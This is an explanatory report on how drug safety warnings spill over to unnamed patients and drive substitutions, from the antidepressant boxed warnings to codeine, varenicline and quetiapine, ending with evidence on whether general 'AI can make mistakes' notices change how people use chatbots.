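Lu and colleagues studied antidepressant use in whole populations rather than in diagnosed patients, using data from 11 US health plans that cared for about 10 million people. They left out late 2003 through the end of 2004, when the warnings and news coverage were still unfolding, and compared use in the last quarter of 2006 with a forecast from the earlier trend. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation that multiplies their rates by enrollment.

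| Age group | Named in the boxed warning by end of 2006? | Change in antidepressant use | Fewer users per 100,000 people | Fewer users in the study population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Yes | −31.0% | 696 | about 7,600 |
| 18–29 | No (FDA added ages 18–24 in 2007) | −24.3% | 1,216 | about 16,700 |
| 30–64 | No | −14.5% | 1,621 | about 80,100 |

The percentage fall was smallest among people aged 30 to 64, but they account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in antidepressant users. The forecasts imply that about 11% of this group would have been taking an antidepressant, compared with about 2% of adolescents. When a warning names a group with few users, even a weak effect on other patients can reach more people than the intended effect on that group.

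These declines look much smaller than those in newly diagnosed patients, mainly because Lu and colleagues also counted people who had been taking antidepressants for years, and warnings affect existing prescriptions less.

Something other than the warnings may have caused part of the adult decline. *Trends in Antidepressant Utilization From 2001 to 2004* notes that several popular SSRIs lost patent protection in or shortly after this period and that new antidepressants came on the market. Lu and colleagues included adults as a control group, but adults' antidepressant use fell too, so comparing against them cannot show what would have happened without a warning.

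The better evidence of spillover is among young adults. Even if the whole 14.5% fall in use among older adults had some other cause that affected everyone equally, that cause would not explain why use among people aged 18 to 29 fell about ten percentage points more before the boxed warning named any of them. When FDA named those under 25 in May 2007, Lu and colleagues saw no further abrupt drop, apparently because doctors and patients had already reacted.

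That reaction may have been reasonable. A doctor who knew that a drug might make a 17-year-old suicidal had good reason to wonder whether it carried the same risk for a 19-year-old. The FDA later decided that the risk extended to age 24, but it did not extend the warning to people over 30.

### The dispute over suicide attempts

Lu and colleagues also reported that suicide attempts among young people rose after the warnings. Because hospitals recorded the cause of injuries inconsistently, they used poisonings by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind, mostly tranquillisers in this case) as a proxy for attempts. By the end of 2006 these poisonings were 21.7% above forecast among adolescents and 33.7% above among young adults, or about 77 extra cases in a population of 2.5 million. Poisonings did not rise significantly among people aged 30 to 64, and suicides did not change in any age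 group.

The BMJ, which had published the study, printed seven critical letters. Most of the criticism concerned the use of poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, according to The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014). Two of the critics, Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, had co-written the paper that Lu and colleagues cited to validate the proxy. Spielmans and colleagues add that Lu and colleagues quoted that paper's figure for British Columbia, where 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. The US figure was 67.2%.

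In *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) conceded that the proxy for suicide attempts was imperfect. In three of their health systems with better records, 62% to 80% of adolescent poisonings were deliberate overdoses. Across all ages, the proxy captured roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts. They argued that missing many attempts makes a real change harder to detect but does not create a false one.

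This defence works only if the proxy's accuracy stayed the same. Let P be the number of poisonings, v the share of them that are suicide attempts, and s the share of all attempts that appear as such poisonings. Then:

attempts = P × v / s

If v and s are constant, a 21.7% rise in poisonings means a 21.7% rise in attempts. But if v had fallen from 75% to 62% when the warnings came out and s had stayed constant, attempts would have hardly changed, because 1.217 × 0.62 / 0.75 is about 1.01. Both values of v are within the range that Lu and colleagues found across their health systems. This hypothetical case doesn't show that v did fall.

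A lack of treatment also hardly explains the results for boys and girls. Antidepressant use fell more among adolescent girls (35%) than among boys (26%), yet poisonings barely changed among girls and roughly doubled among boys, though the estimate for boys has a very wide confidence interval. Among young adults, poisonings rose in both sexes, but the rise disappeared when the researchers counted poisonings by drugs of every kind. Among adolescents, poisonings still rose on that measure, but by less (13.9%).

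Other objections are less convincing. Antidepressant use among the young did fall by less than one percentage point, as Spielmans and colleagues stress (0.70 points for adolescents). But only about 2.3% of adolescents would have been taking an antidepressant without the warnings, so use fell by about 30%. The figures imply about one extra poisoning for every 350 adolescents who went without the drug, which is not an implausible rate for young people with depression. They also argue that fewer prescriptions should leave young people with fewer psychotropic drugs to overdose on, but the poisonings counted in the proxy mainly involved tranquillisers, which an adolescent can take from a relative's cupboard.

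The use of population-level data is a more serious weakness. Lu and colleagues accept that their data cannot show whether the young people who went untreated were the ones who poisoned themselves. Unmeasured social changes can also distort comparisons of whole populations. Spielmans and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which suicides were lower where antidepressant sales were higher, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for factors such as unemployment and alcohol sales.

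Lu and colleagues replied that they had chosen the date in advance and had found an abrupt change rather than a gradual one. This makes slow social trends a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out other sudden changes, such as emergency doctors becoming more alert to overdoses because of the publicity. Barber and two colleagues also listed five other data sources that showed no increase in suicide attempts or deaths. Lu and colleagues answered that one of them, on emergency visits for self-harm, seemed to show spikes in 2004 and 2005 but did not go back far enough for them to draw a conclusion.

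The evidence on deaths is even weaker. Much of the early alarm came from a 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues, who reported that youth suicides in the US rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the FDA did not require the boxed warning until October 2004, and that the rate hardly changed in 2005. The 2007 study also reported a 49% rise in suicides among young people in the Netherlands. Deaths there rose from 34 to 51, then dropped to 48 the next year.

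A 2020 analysis by Lu and other researchers linked the warnings to more suicide deaths among adolescents and young adults. Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, replied that antidepressant use among the young had returned to its earlier level by 2009. They also cited research in which use did not fall among children with severe impairment or adolescents with major depressive disorder, but did fall among those with other diagnoses, such as dysthymia, a long-lasting and usually milder depression. If that is right, doctors cut back mainly for patients who stood to benefit less from the drugs, and the response was better calibrated than the totals suggest.

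Soumerai and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their 2024 review that marked increases in poisonings and suicides followed the fall in care. Soumerai, quoted in Patient Care Online (2024), recommends that the FDA consider moving the boxed warning into the routine warnings or removing it. He was also the senior author of the 2014 study, so the review is not an independent check on that work.

Despite this dispute, the evidence still shows that prescribing and diagnosis fell and that recorded poisonings rose. The critics think the falls were smaller and shorter than the headlines suggested. At least one other group of critics accepted the rise in poisonings, according to Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Mosholder and colleagues*. No one has proven that the warnings led to more suicide attempts or deaths.

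There is no good evidence that the warnings prevented suicidal behaviour either. The trials showed that antidepressants can increase suicidality in young people, but they could not show whether a warning would reduce it, because that depends on how doctors and families respond to the warning.

### The acetaminophen briefing

On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump told a White House briefing that acetaminophen was linked to a "very increased risk of autism". He advised pregnant women to take it only when they could not "tough it out", according to Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* (2026).

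The evidence did not support this advice. The most important study followed nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden and compared siblings whose mother had taken acetaminophen in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share parents and much of their genetic risk, so the comparison removes many of the family differences that can make a harmless drug look dangerous. The study found no increase in autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Another sibling study reached the same result in 2026 (Cunningham, 2026, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*). The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy (The Highland County Press, *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*).

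In a research letter in The Lancet in March 2026, physicians Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used electronic records from more than 1,600 US hospitals to compare weekly orders after the briefing with a forecast from earlier patterns. Between the briefing and 7 December, emergency orders of acetaminophen for pregnant patients were 10% below forecast, a drop of 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits (HealthDay, 2026). Orders were 16% below forecast in the first month, with a peak gap of 20% in the third week, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). The gap must have averaged about 6% over the remaining weeks, so the effect was already fading.

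Orders for non-pregnant women of the same age did not change significantly. The researchers had 853,216 visits by these women and 88,857 by pregnant patients, so they would probably have noticed even a small spillover. The comparison also makes a drug shortage or a general change in emergency care a less likely explanation, because either should have affected both groups. Faust and Barnett still caution that their design cannot prove that the briefing caused the fall.

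The claim was so poorly supported that the ideal response would have been no change. The whole 10% fall was therefore an overcorrection, even though it does not appear to have spread to other women.

Several differences from the antidepressant case could explain why this warning did not affect patients it did not name. Pregnancy is clearly defined, and doctors and patients usually know about it. The supposed harm was also to the fetus, so a woman who was not pregnant had no reason to worry about it. With antidepressants, the supposed harm was to the person taking the drug, and turning 18 does not obviously remove it.

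However, the acetaminophen study covers only 11 weeks of care in emergency departments. Most people buy acetaminophen without a prescription, so the study could not show whether non-pregnant women were taking less of it at home. The published figures also do not show whether pregnant women became more wary of other medicines.

### Why the antidepressant warnings spread

One explanation is that doctors and patients applied the warning to everyone who takes the drug, because they remembered "antidepressants can make people suicidal" but forgot "in children". The results by age fit this explanation. So does the lack of extra monitoring, since people who remember only the danger will also forget what FDA asked them to do about it. The 2012 review supports the explanation more directly, because it found low awareness of specific recommendations. But none of the antidepressant studies asked doctors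 what they remembered or believed. Some doctors may have known exactly what FDA wrote and concluded that adults were probably at risk too. They may also have read the parts of FDA's messages that did mention adults.

Differences between general practitioners and psychiatrists are consistent with poor recall of the warning's details. By September 2005, general practitioners' share of new depression diagnoses among children was 32% below its forecast, while psychiatrists' share was 19% above. Psychiatrists presumably knew more about the evidence and were more confident in using the drugs. However, general practitioners may have referred more children to psychiatrists, which would have been a sensible response to the warning. Valuck and colleagues found no similar shift towards psychiatrists among adults.

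News coverage probably made the message less precise. Lu and colleagues write that many stories relied on anecdotes and emphasised the danger to children and adolescents. They quote a Washington Post headline that mentioned children and a New York Times headline, "FDA links drugs to being suicidal", that gave no age group. In the Netherlands and the UK, changes in SSRI use between 2000 and 2010 coincided with periods of intense coverage. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* calls this association strong but not causal. It also reports that the changes were temporary and that SSRI use doubled over the decade.

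These studies cannot separate the effect of the coverage from that of the warning itself. Coverage may have contributed, because FDA announced the 2007 extension in only one further communication and no abrupt fall followed. But by then FDA had also changed the message, urging doctors to weigh the risk of leaving depression untreated. Publicity alone does not seem to cause spillover, since the acetaminophen claim came from the president and still affected only the group it named.

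Doctors may also have feared being sued if a patient was harmed after a prominent warning. None of these studies tested this, and the pattern of results offers it little support. Legal risk should have been greatest for patients under 18, so it could help explain the large fall in that group, but not why use also fell among people over 30. A doctor worried about lawsuits would also have had a strong reason to follow FDA's advice on monitoring. Researchers could test this by comparing states where malpractice claims are easier or harder to bring.

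The drop in diagnoses is the best-documented part of the process, since Libby and colleagues and Valuck and colleagues both measured it directly. It shows how spillover reached some patients, but not what caused the spillover. Doctors who were reluctant to prescribe an antidepressant may have had less reason to look for depression, and patients or parents who had heard frightening news may have been less willing to mention symptoms. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities using insurance claims. Some doctors may also have kept treating depression but recorded it as something else.

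Studies of diagnosed patients understate the spillover because diagnoses also fell. Among adults, diagnoses in 2005 were about 72% of the forecast. Of those diagnosed in September of that year, the share who filled an SSRI prescription was about 42% of its forecast. Multiplying the two suggests that the number of adults who started an SSRI after a new diagnosis was about 30% of what the earlier trend implied. That is a fall of about 70%, but a study of diagnosed patients alone would have put it at about 58%.

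## What do doctors and patients use in place of a drug with a warning?

A drug warning improves health only if patients do better on whatever replaces the drug. After a European warning about the painkiller diclofenac, Danish patients who stopped taking it became more likely to switch to paracetamol, which was probably safer. In France, tramadol partly replaced codeine for children, although tramadol can be dangerous for the same reason as codeine. In the US veterans' health system, use of the smoking-cessation drug varenicline fell by two-thirds in a year, which left many smokers with a less effective treatment or none.

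Suppose a drug seriously harms 10 in every 1,000 people who take it, and 300 people stop taking it after a warning. The warning prevents about 3 serious harms. If 200 of those people switch to a drug that seriously harms 15 in 1,000, the new drug causes about 3 serious harms, which cancels the benefit. The other 100 go untreated, and any harm from their illness makes the overall result worse than with no warning. A study that counted only prescriptions for the first drug would not measure any of these harms.

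Few studies follow individual patients from one drug to the next. Most compare total use of two drugs over time, which can show that use of one rose as use of the other fell, but not that the same patients switched.

### Switches to safer drugs

In June 2013, the European Medicines Agency concluded that diclofenac raised the risk of heart attacks and similar events. It advised using the lowest dose for the shortest time and ruled the drug out for some patients. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* measured how many people in four countries switched to other prescribed painkillers after they stopped taking diclofenac. The table shows how the share switching to each type changed immediately after the warning, in percentage points. NSAIDs are anti-inflammatory painkillers such as diclofenac and ibuprofen.

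| Country | Paracetamol | Other NSAIDs (pills or injections) | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | +5.92* | −0.31 | −1.28* |
| Netherlands | −0.02 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| England | +0.25 | +1.51* | +0.28 |
| Scotland | +0.50* | +5.21* | +0.12* |

*Statistically significant.

After the warning about diclofenac, Scottish patients mostly moved to closely related drugs, which can carry some of the same heart risk, while Danish patients moved to paracetamol and away from opioids. By the usual measure, the share of people starting diclofenac, the warning worked better in Scotland, where that share fell immediately by 0.67 percentage points. It did not fall significantly in Denmark. The records leave out painkillers bought without a prescription, so Danes who began getting paracetamol by prescription instead of buying it over the counter could look as if they had switched to it from another drug.

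The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows how judgments about switching drugs can change over time. In May 2007, a pooled analysis of trials linked it to heart attacks, and US and European regulators issued warnings the same month. Pioglitazone, the other drug in its class, seemed safer for the heart. *Utilisation trends of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone in Australia* (Niyomnaitham, Page and colleagues, 2014) found that rosiglitazone use fell from a peak of 1.96 daily doses per 1,000 people in January 2007 to below 0.5 by May 2009. Pioglitazone had been less than half as common, but it overtook rosiglitazone in September 2008, and its rise nearly mirrored rosiglitazone's decline.

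Among the UK patients covered by *Risk of Death and Cardiovascular Outcomes with Thiazolidinediones*, the number starting rosiglitazone fell from 4,583 in 2006 to 474 in 2008, while the number starting pioglitazone rose from 1,543 to 4,660. The rise equals about three-quarters of the fall, which gives a rough idea of how completely pioglitazone replaced rosiglitazone.

In mid-2011, regulators warned that pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer. Its use fell by 17% in Australia and 24% in the UK, according to *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*. Niyomnaitham and colleagues put the incidence of bladder cancer at about 3 cases per 1,000 pioglitazone users, so the switch to pioglitazone may still have been good for people at high risk of a heart attack. But doctors who switched patients in 2007 and 2008 didn't know about the cancer risk. A drug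 may lack a warning because it is safer or because researchers haven't found its problems yet.

Some patients on rosiglitazone were hard to switch. Rawson and Ross Terres (2013), in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, counted patients by how many diabetes drugs they took. Between May 2007 and December 2010, the number taking rosiglitazone alone fell by 80%, but the number taking it with at least two other diabetes drugs fell by only 65%, even though Canada's regulator had reminded doctors that rosiglitazone was not approved for three-drug combinations. These patients usually had more advanced diabetes, and their doctors may have struggled to find anything else that controlled it. Both researchers worked for GlaxoSmithKline, which made rosiglitazone, and they had no data on what patients took instead.

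### Switches to drugs with a similar risk

Codeine relieves pain because the body turns it into morphine. Some people inherit genes that make this happen unusually fast, so an ordinary dose can give them enough morphine to stop their breathing. In 2013, the FDA added a boxed warning against giving codeine to children after tonsil and adenoid surgery. A review had identified 13 codeine-related deaths after operations, according to *Opioid Prescribing Patterns After Pediatric Adenotonsillectomy*. That April, the French regulator restricted codeine for children under 12 and after tonsil and adenoid surgery.

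*Opioid Analgesic Prescription in French Children* (Choufi, Mounier and colleagues, 2021) used national insurance records to count the children aged 15 and under who received each opioid.

| Children per 10,000 who received | 2012 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeine | 308.5 | 36.3 | −272.2 |
| Tramadol | 34.7 | 94.6 | +59.9 |
| Strong opioids, such as morphine | 0.9 | 2.6 | +1.7 |
| Any opioid | 347.5 | 130.2 | −217.3 |

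The rise in tramadol equals about 22% of the fall in codeine. Tramadol was a poor replacement because the same enzyme activates both drugs, so children who process codeine too fast are also at risk from tramadol. Choufi and colleagues cite a five-year-old with this trait who fell into a coma after taking tramadol for tonsil surgery. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* adds that tramadol can cause seizures and calls its reputation as a safer option a common misunderstanding. The FDA restricted tramadol for children under 12 in April 2017, about four years after the codeine warning. In France, doctors could still prescribe it to children aged three and older.

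Doctors did not replace most of the lost codeine prescriptions with another opioid. Opioid use fell by 96% among children under three, for whom tramadol was not authorised. Doctors could give them oral morphine from six months of age, but only 454 children under three received it in the second half of 2018. Choufi and colleagues could not tell whether doctors had overused opioids before or were undertreating pain afterwards, because they had no data on paracetamol or ibuprofen or on why doctors prescribed each drug. France's health authority recommends ibuprofen and similar drugs first for moderate to severe pain, so many of these children may have been no worse off without an opioid.

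The French study compares different years and has no control group, and it examines a restriction, which is stronger than a warning. Still, the comparison between codeine and tramadol is unusually clear because the same enzyme acts on both. A doctor who understood why codeine was dangerous would also have had reason to avoid tramadol.

The evidence on droperidol, a drug for nausea after surgery, is weaker. On 4 December 2001, FDA gave it a boxed warning because the drug can delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats (QT prolongation), which can cause a fatal heart rhythm. FDA recommended a heart tracing before each dose and monitoring for two to three hours afterwards. Sales fell by 90% within a year, according to *The Incidence of QT Prolongation and Torsades des Pointes*.

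Droperidol's replacements included the 5-HT3 antagonists, a class of anti-nausea drugs. The best known, ondansetron, also prolongs the QT interval, according to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*. But doctors could give it without the monitoring advised for droperidol. Avoiding droperidol was easier than doing the tests, as with other drugs that come with monitoring advice.

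The evidence for the warning was also weak at the doses used for nausea. Researchers at Duke University reviewed the case reports behind the warning, according to *Perioperative utility of amisulpride and dopamine receptor antagonist antiemetics*. They found only ten serious heart events at doses of 1.25 mg or less, and each had other possible causes. Most of the deaths followed doses of 25 to 250 mg.

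Nobody knows whether patients ended up worse off after the droperidol warning. *Antiemetic prophylaxis with droperidol in morphine-based intravenous patient-controlled analgesia* notes that no study has compared rates of postoperative nausea and vomiting before and after the warning. Manufacturing problems later made droperidol scarce, so the warning explains only part of its long absence from hospitals.

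### Weaker treatment or none

The FDA approved varenicline in May 2006. On 20 November 2007, it issued its first communication about suicidal thoughts and aggressive or erratic behaviour in people taking the drug. It followed with a public health advisory on 1 February 2008 and a boxed warning on 1 July 2009. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016, after a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric effects.

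*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) counted the patients who received each treatment in the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for veterans. Varenicline use peaked at 32,581 patients in the first quarter of 2008. A year after the advisory, it had fallen 68.7% to 10,182. It fell another 18.5% in the year after the boxed warning and reached a low of 5,990 in early 2014.

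The number of patients using nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum, rose by 32.1% in the year after the advisory, from 55,728 to 73,629. That is 17,901 more patients, while the number on varenicline fell by 22,399. If all the extra patients would otherwise have taken varenicline, about four-fifths of the missing varenicline patients used nicotine replacement, which is less effective, and the other fifth used neither. However, Desai and colleagues did not track individuals, and nicotine replacement might have grown anyway. These figures also leave out bupropion, another smoking-cessation drug, which received a boxed warning on the same day as varenicline.

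FDA's messages were only one cause. In 2008, a congressional committee held a hearing on why the veterans' system was still giving a "suicide-inducing drug" to veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. The system also repeatedly issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess suicide risk before and during treatment. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, varenicline prescriptions fell by 38.0% in the year after the advisory. This fall is probably a better guide to the advisory's effect without the extra pressure.

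Desai and colleagues also projected how many deaths the fall in varenicline use might have caused. They assumed that without the warnings, use would have stayed at its 2008 rate from 2009 to 2016, and that 411,712 more patients would therefore have been treated. A large primary care study had found 4.99 more long-term quitters for every 100 people treated with varenicline rather than nicotine replacement. At that rate, about 20,544 people kept smoking who would otherwise have quit. Using death rates from a quitting programme outside the veterans' system, the researchers estimated that this could have led to 454 deaths, or about one for every 45 people who did not quit.

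Some of these assumptions may make the estimate too high. The study counted patients again in each quarter they received the drug, so someone whose 12-week course ran from March to May counted twice. The 411,712 figure averages about 12,900 extra patients in each of 32 quarters, which suggests that it is a sum of quarterly counts and includes many people more than once. The projection also leaves out any harm the warnings prevented. A British study that followed patients for two years found no difference in deaths between those who took varenicline and those who used nicotine replacement.

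Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. Varenicline use was already falling sharply during 2008, so the rate for that year understates what doctors would have prescribed without the warnings. Desai and colleagues also assumed no further growth, although use had been rising quickly. They counted only deaths, not the heart attacks, strokes and lung disease that people survived. They acknowledge that readers may find the estimate speculative, and the fall in use is far better established than the number of deaths.

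Varenicline is therefore only partly an example of people going without treatment. The drop in depression diagnoses after the antidepressant warnings is a clearer one, because a patient without a diagnosis is unlikely to be treated.

### Restrictions on benzodiazepines and antipsychotics

Benzodiazepines are sedatives, such as Valium, that doctors prescribe for anxiety and poor sleep. Most research on what replaces them examines prescribing after legal or financial restrictions. These restrictions make the drug impossible, harder or more expensive to prescribe, while a warning leaves the choice to the doctor. The studies can therefore show which substitutes doctors choose, but they probably overstate how often doctors would switch after a warning.

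In 1989, New York State began requiring special three-part forms for benzodiazepine prescriptions. Prescribing fell by up to 60% within a year and prescriptions for alternatives rose, according to Kollen, van der Veen and colleagues (2012), in *Discontinuation of reimbursement of benzodiazepines in the Netherlands*. Their own study examined a milder measure: Dutch insurers stopped paying for most benzodiazepine use in January 2009. The average user then received about 1.7 fewer days of the drug per quarter, a fall of roughly a tenth, but the study did not measure what people took instead.

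*Beyond Prescriptions Monitoring Programs* (Oldenhof, Anderson-Wurf and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens when governments track prescriptions in a database and alert doctors to high doses or risky combinations. It describes a "substitution effect", in which doctors turn to drugs that the database does not track, such as sedating antipsychotics for sleep. It also describes a "chilling effect", in which doctors cut off patients who need the drug. Stopping benzodiazepines suddenly can cause severe withdrawal symptoms, so no treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than staying on the drug.

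Something similar may have happened with antipsychotics in US nursing homes. In 2012, the federal government began a campaign to reduce their use in people with dementia, and then started grading homes on how many long-stay residents received them. Antipsychotic use fell substantially. But *Prescribing Trends and Associated Outcomes of Antiepileptic Drugs and Other Psychotropic Medications* reports signs that homes increased their use of mood-stabilising epilepsy drugs, which the government did not monitor. *Drug Substitution as a Potential Unintended Consequence of Antipsychotic Deprescribing* (Kirkham, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence for such switches as limited.

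Trends in Australia look much the same. Between 2011 and 2020, the share of general practice patients aged 85 or over with dementia who received an antipsychotic fell from 19.8% to 12.8%. The share on epilepsy drugs rose from 8.1% to 11.2%, and the share on opioids rose from 11.8% to 14.2%. About a quarter of these patients took several drugs that act on the mind in both years, according to *Ten-Year Trends in Psychotropic Prescribing and Polypharmacy in Australian General Practice Patients*. Nobody has tied these long-run trends to a particular warning.

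### Feared switches that did not happen

The best evidence that doctors don't automatically substitute another treatment comes from a randomised trial. In 2015, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, identified 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of the antipsychotic quetiapine. It sent a random half of them three letters saying that their prescribing was under review and high compared with their peers'. The other half received letters about an unrelated regulation. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) followed these doctors' patients with dementia until the end of 2018.

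Among patients living at home, the letters cut quetiapine use by 1.5 days per quarter, or 14.8%. Use of other antipsychotics rose by 0.1 days, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.3. Even at the top of that range, these drugs would have replaced only about a fifth of the lost quetiapine. The doctors did not prescribe more antidepressants, sedatives or mood stabilisers either.

The result for nursing homes is less conclusive. Quetiapine use fell by 0.7 days, and use of other antipsychotics rose by 0.4 days (interval −0.2 to 0.9). The rise could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with other antipsychotics fully replacing the quetiapine. Agitated behaviour was no more common among residents whose doctors received the letters, and their cognitive function was about the same.

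The Medicare letters differed from an ordinary safety warning because they were about overprescribing and implied possible enforcement. But the response to them shows that doctors don't always replace a drug they stop prescribing. In Scotland, too, prescribing of sleeping pills and antidepressants rose only slightly and briefly after the 2004 antipsychotic warning.

Patients did not switch to opioids in large numbers after warnings about other painkillers either. After the diclofenac warning, the rise in opioids in Scotland was only 0.12 points, and in Denmark switching to opioids fell. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* followed older women after rofecoxib (Vioxx) was discredited over heart risks. Women who had taken it continuously started another drug of the same class at 4.6 times the rate of those who had taken it on and off. They started opioids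 at only 1.2 times the rate, a difference that could be due to chance. Rofecoxib's maker withdrew it from sale, so these women had to stop taking it whether or not they had a good alternative.

### When a switch is likely to be harmful

Three conditions seem to make a harmful switch more likely, although no study has tested them together and the cases are few.

The first factor in harmful switches is a visible warning on one drug and none on its rivals. Doctors could easily take the missing warning as evidence of safety, as many seem to have done with tramadol. The rival may have the same flaw, as tramadol and ondansetron did, or a different one that nobody has found yet, as pioglitazone did. A warning on a single drug is not enough to cause a harmful switch, though, since the quetiapine letters also named only one drug and no such switch followed.

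A patient must also still need treatment for a doctor to look for a substitute. A child in pain after surgery or a patient who is vomiting needs something for it, so the doctor looks for the closest alternative. Antipsychotics do little for most people with dementia, so many of the patients in the quetiapine trial probably needed no replacement. If patients badly need treatment and no substitute works, they may stay on the drug, as many Canadians with advanced diabetes did.

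The third condition is that nobody has recommended a good alternative. The main European measures on diclofenac concerned doses and which patients should avoid it. Doctors in the four countries then chose different replacements, presumably following local habits. A recommended alternative helps only if it avoids the original danger. In 2016, France's health authority named tramadol as a possible replacement for codeine, but urged caution because the body processes the two drugs in the same way.

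## Does a general statement that an AI can be wrong change how people use it?

A one-line warning that an AI can make mistakes usually has little effect on behaviour. In one randomised trial, medical students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis about equally often with and without such a warning. In other experiments, people who had read a warning accepted fewer wrong answers, but mostly on tasks where they would have done better by relying less on the AI overall. There is little evidence that general warnings help people tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones.

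### What AI companies tell users now

OpenAI's warning to ChatGPT users reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other chatbots have carried similar general warnings.

European law will require more than a general warning, but only for some systems. Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Providers must supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people. This is much closer to a failure description than to a general warning. However, the instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, and the nurse who reads its output may never see them. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk, so Article 13 does not require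 the line under the text box or more specific information about their limitations.

Article 13 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (VdA, a Portuguese law firm). The amendments mainly move deadlines and keep the Act's basic approach, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, so providers should still expect to write the instructions that Article 13 requires.

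Companies may also hope that a warning will protect them in court. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) think this protection is limited. They cite the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

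### How little one sentence conveys

The same sentence can sit beneath models that behave very differently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this "hallucination rate" as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

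In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% at maximum effort and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so changing a model's settings can also affect how often it guesses.

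The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model doesn't get right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. For example, two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and never give partly right answers. If the first has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 questions. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives about 1 wrong answer and declines 29. About 20% of the answers a user receives from the first model are then wrong, compared with under 2% from the second. The statement "can make mistakes" is true of both models, but users have far more reason to check the first one's answers.

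### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three deliberately ambiguous cases, each with signs of two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. After each choice, the student read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and could then switch. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the feedback with or without a prominent warning.

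Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% baseline, that interval corresponds to a switching rate of roughly 8% to 32% with the warning, so the warning could have halved or doubled switching without the trial detecting it. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that the warning had no effect.

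Kıyak and colleagues think the warning made no difference because the students were already close to a "behavioural floor". The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 that an earlier meta-analysis had found for advice in general. If the students already had little trust in ChatGPT, a warning might not reduce their use of its advice any further.

This is plausible, but the comparison with 0.30 is shaky. In a choice between two diagnoses, a student can only stay or switch, so each decision has a weight of 0 or 1 and the average is the share of decisions in which the student switched. A student who became much less sure but kept the first diagnosis counts as having ignored the advice, whereas in a study where people estimate numbers, the same student could move part of the way and count as partly persuaded. The 15% switching rate could also have fallen further. To test whether there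 is a floor, researchers would need to give the same warning to people who rely heavily on the AI and see whether it has a larger effect on them.

Apart from any effect on their final choice, the warning may have made students more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning gave an explanation, compared with 51% of the others. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

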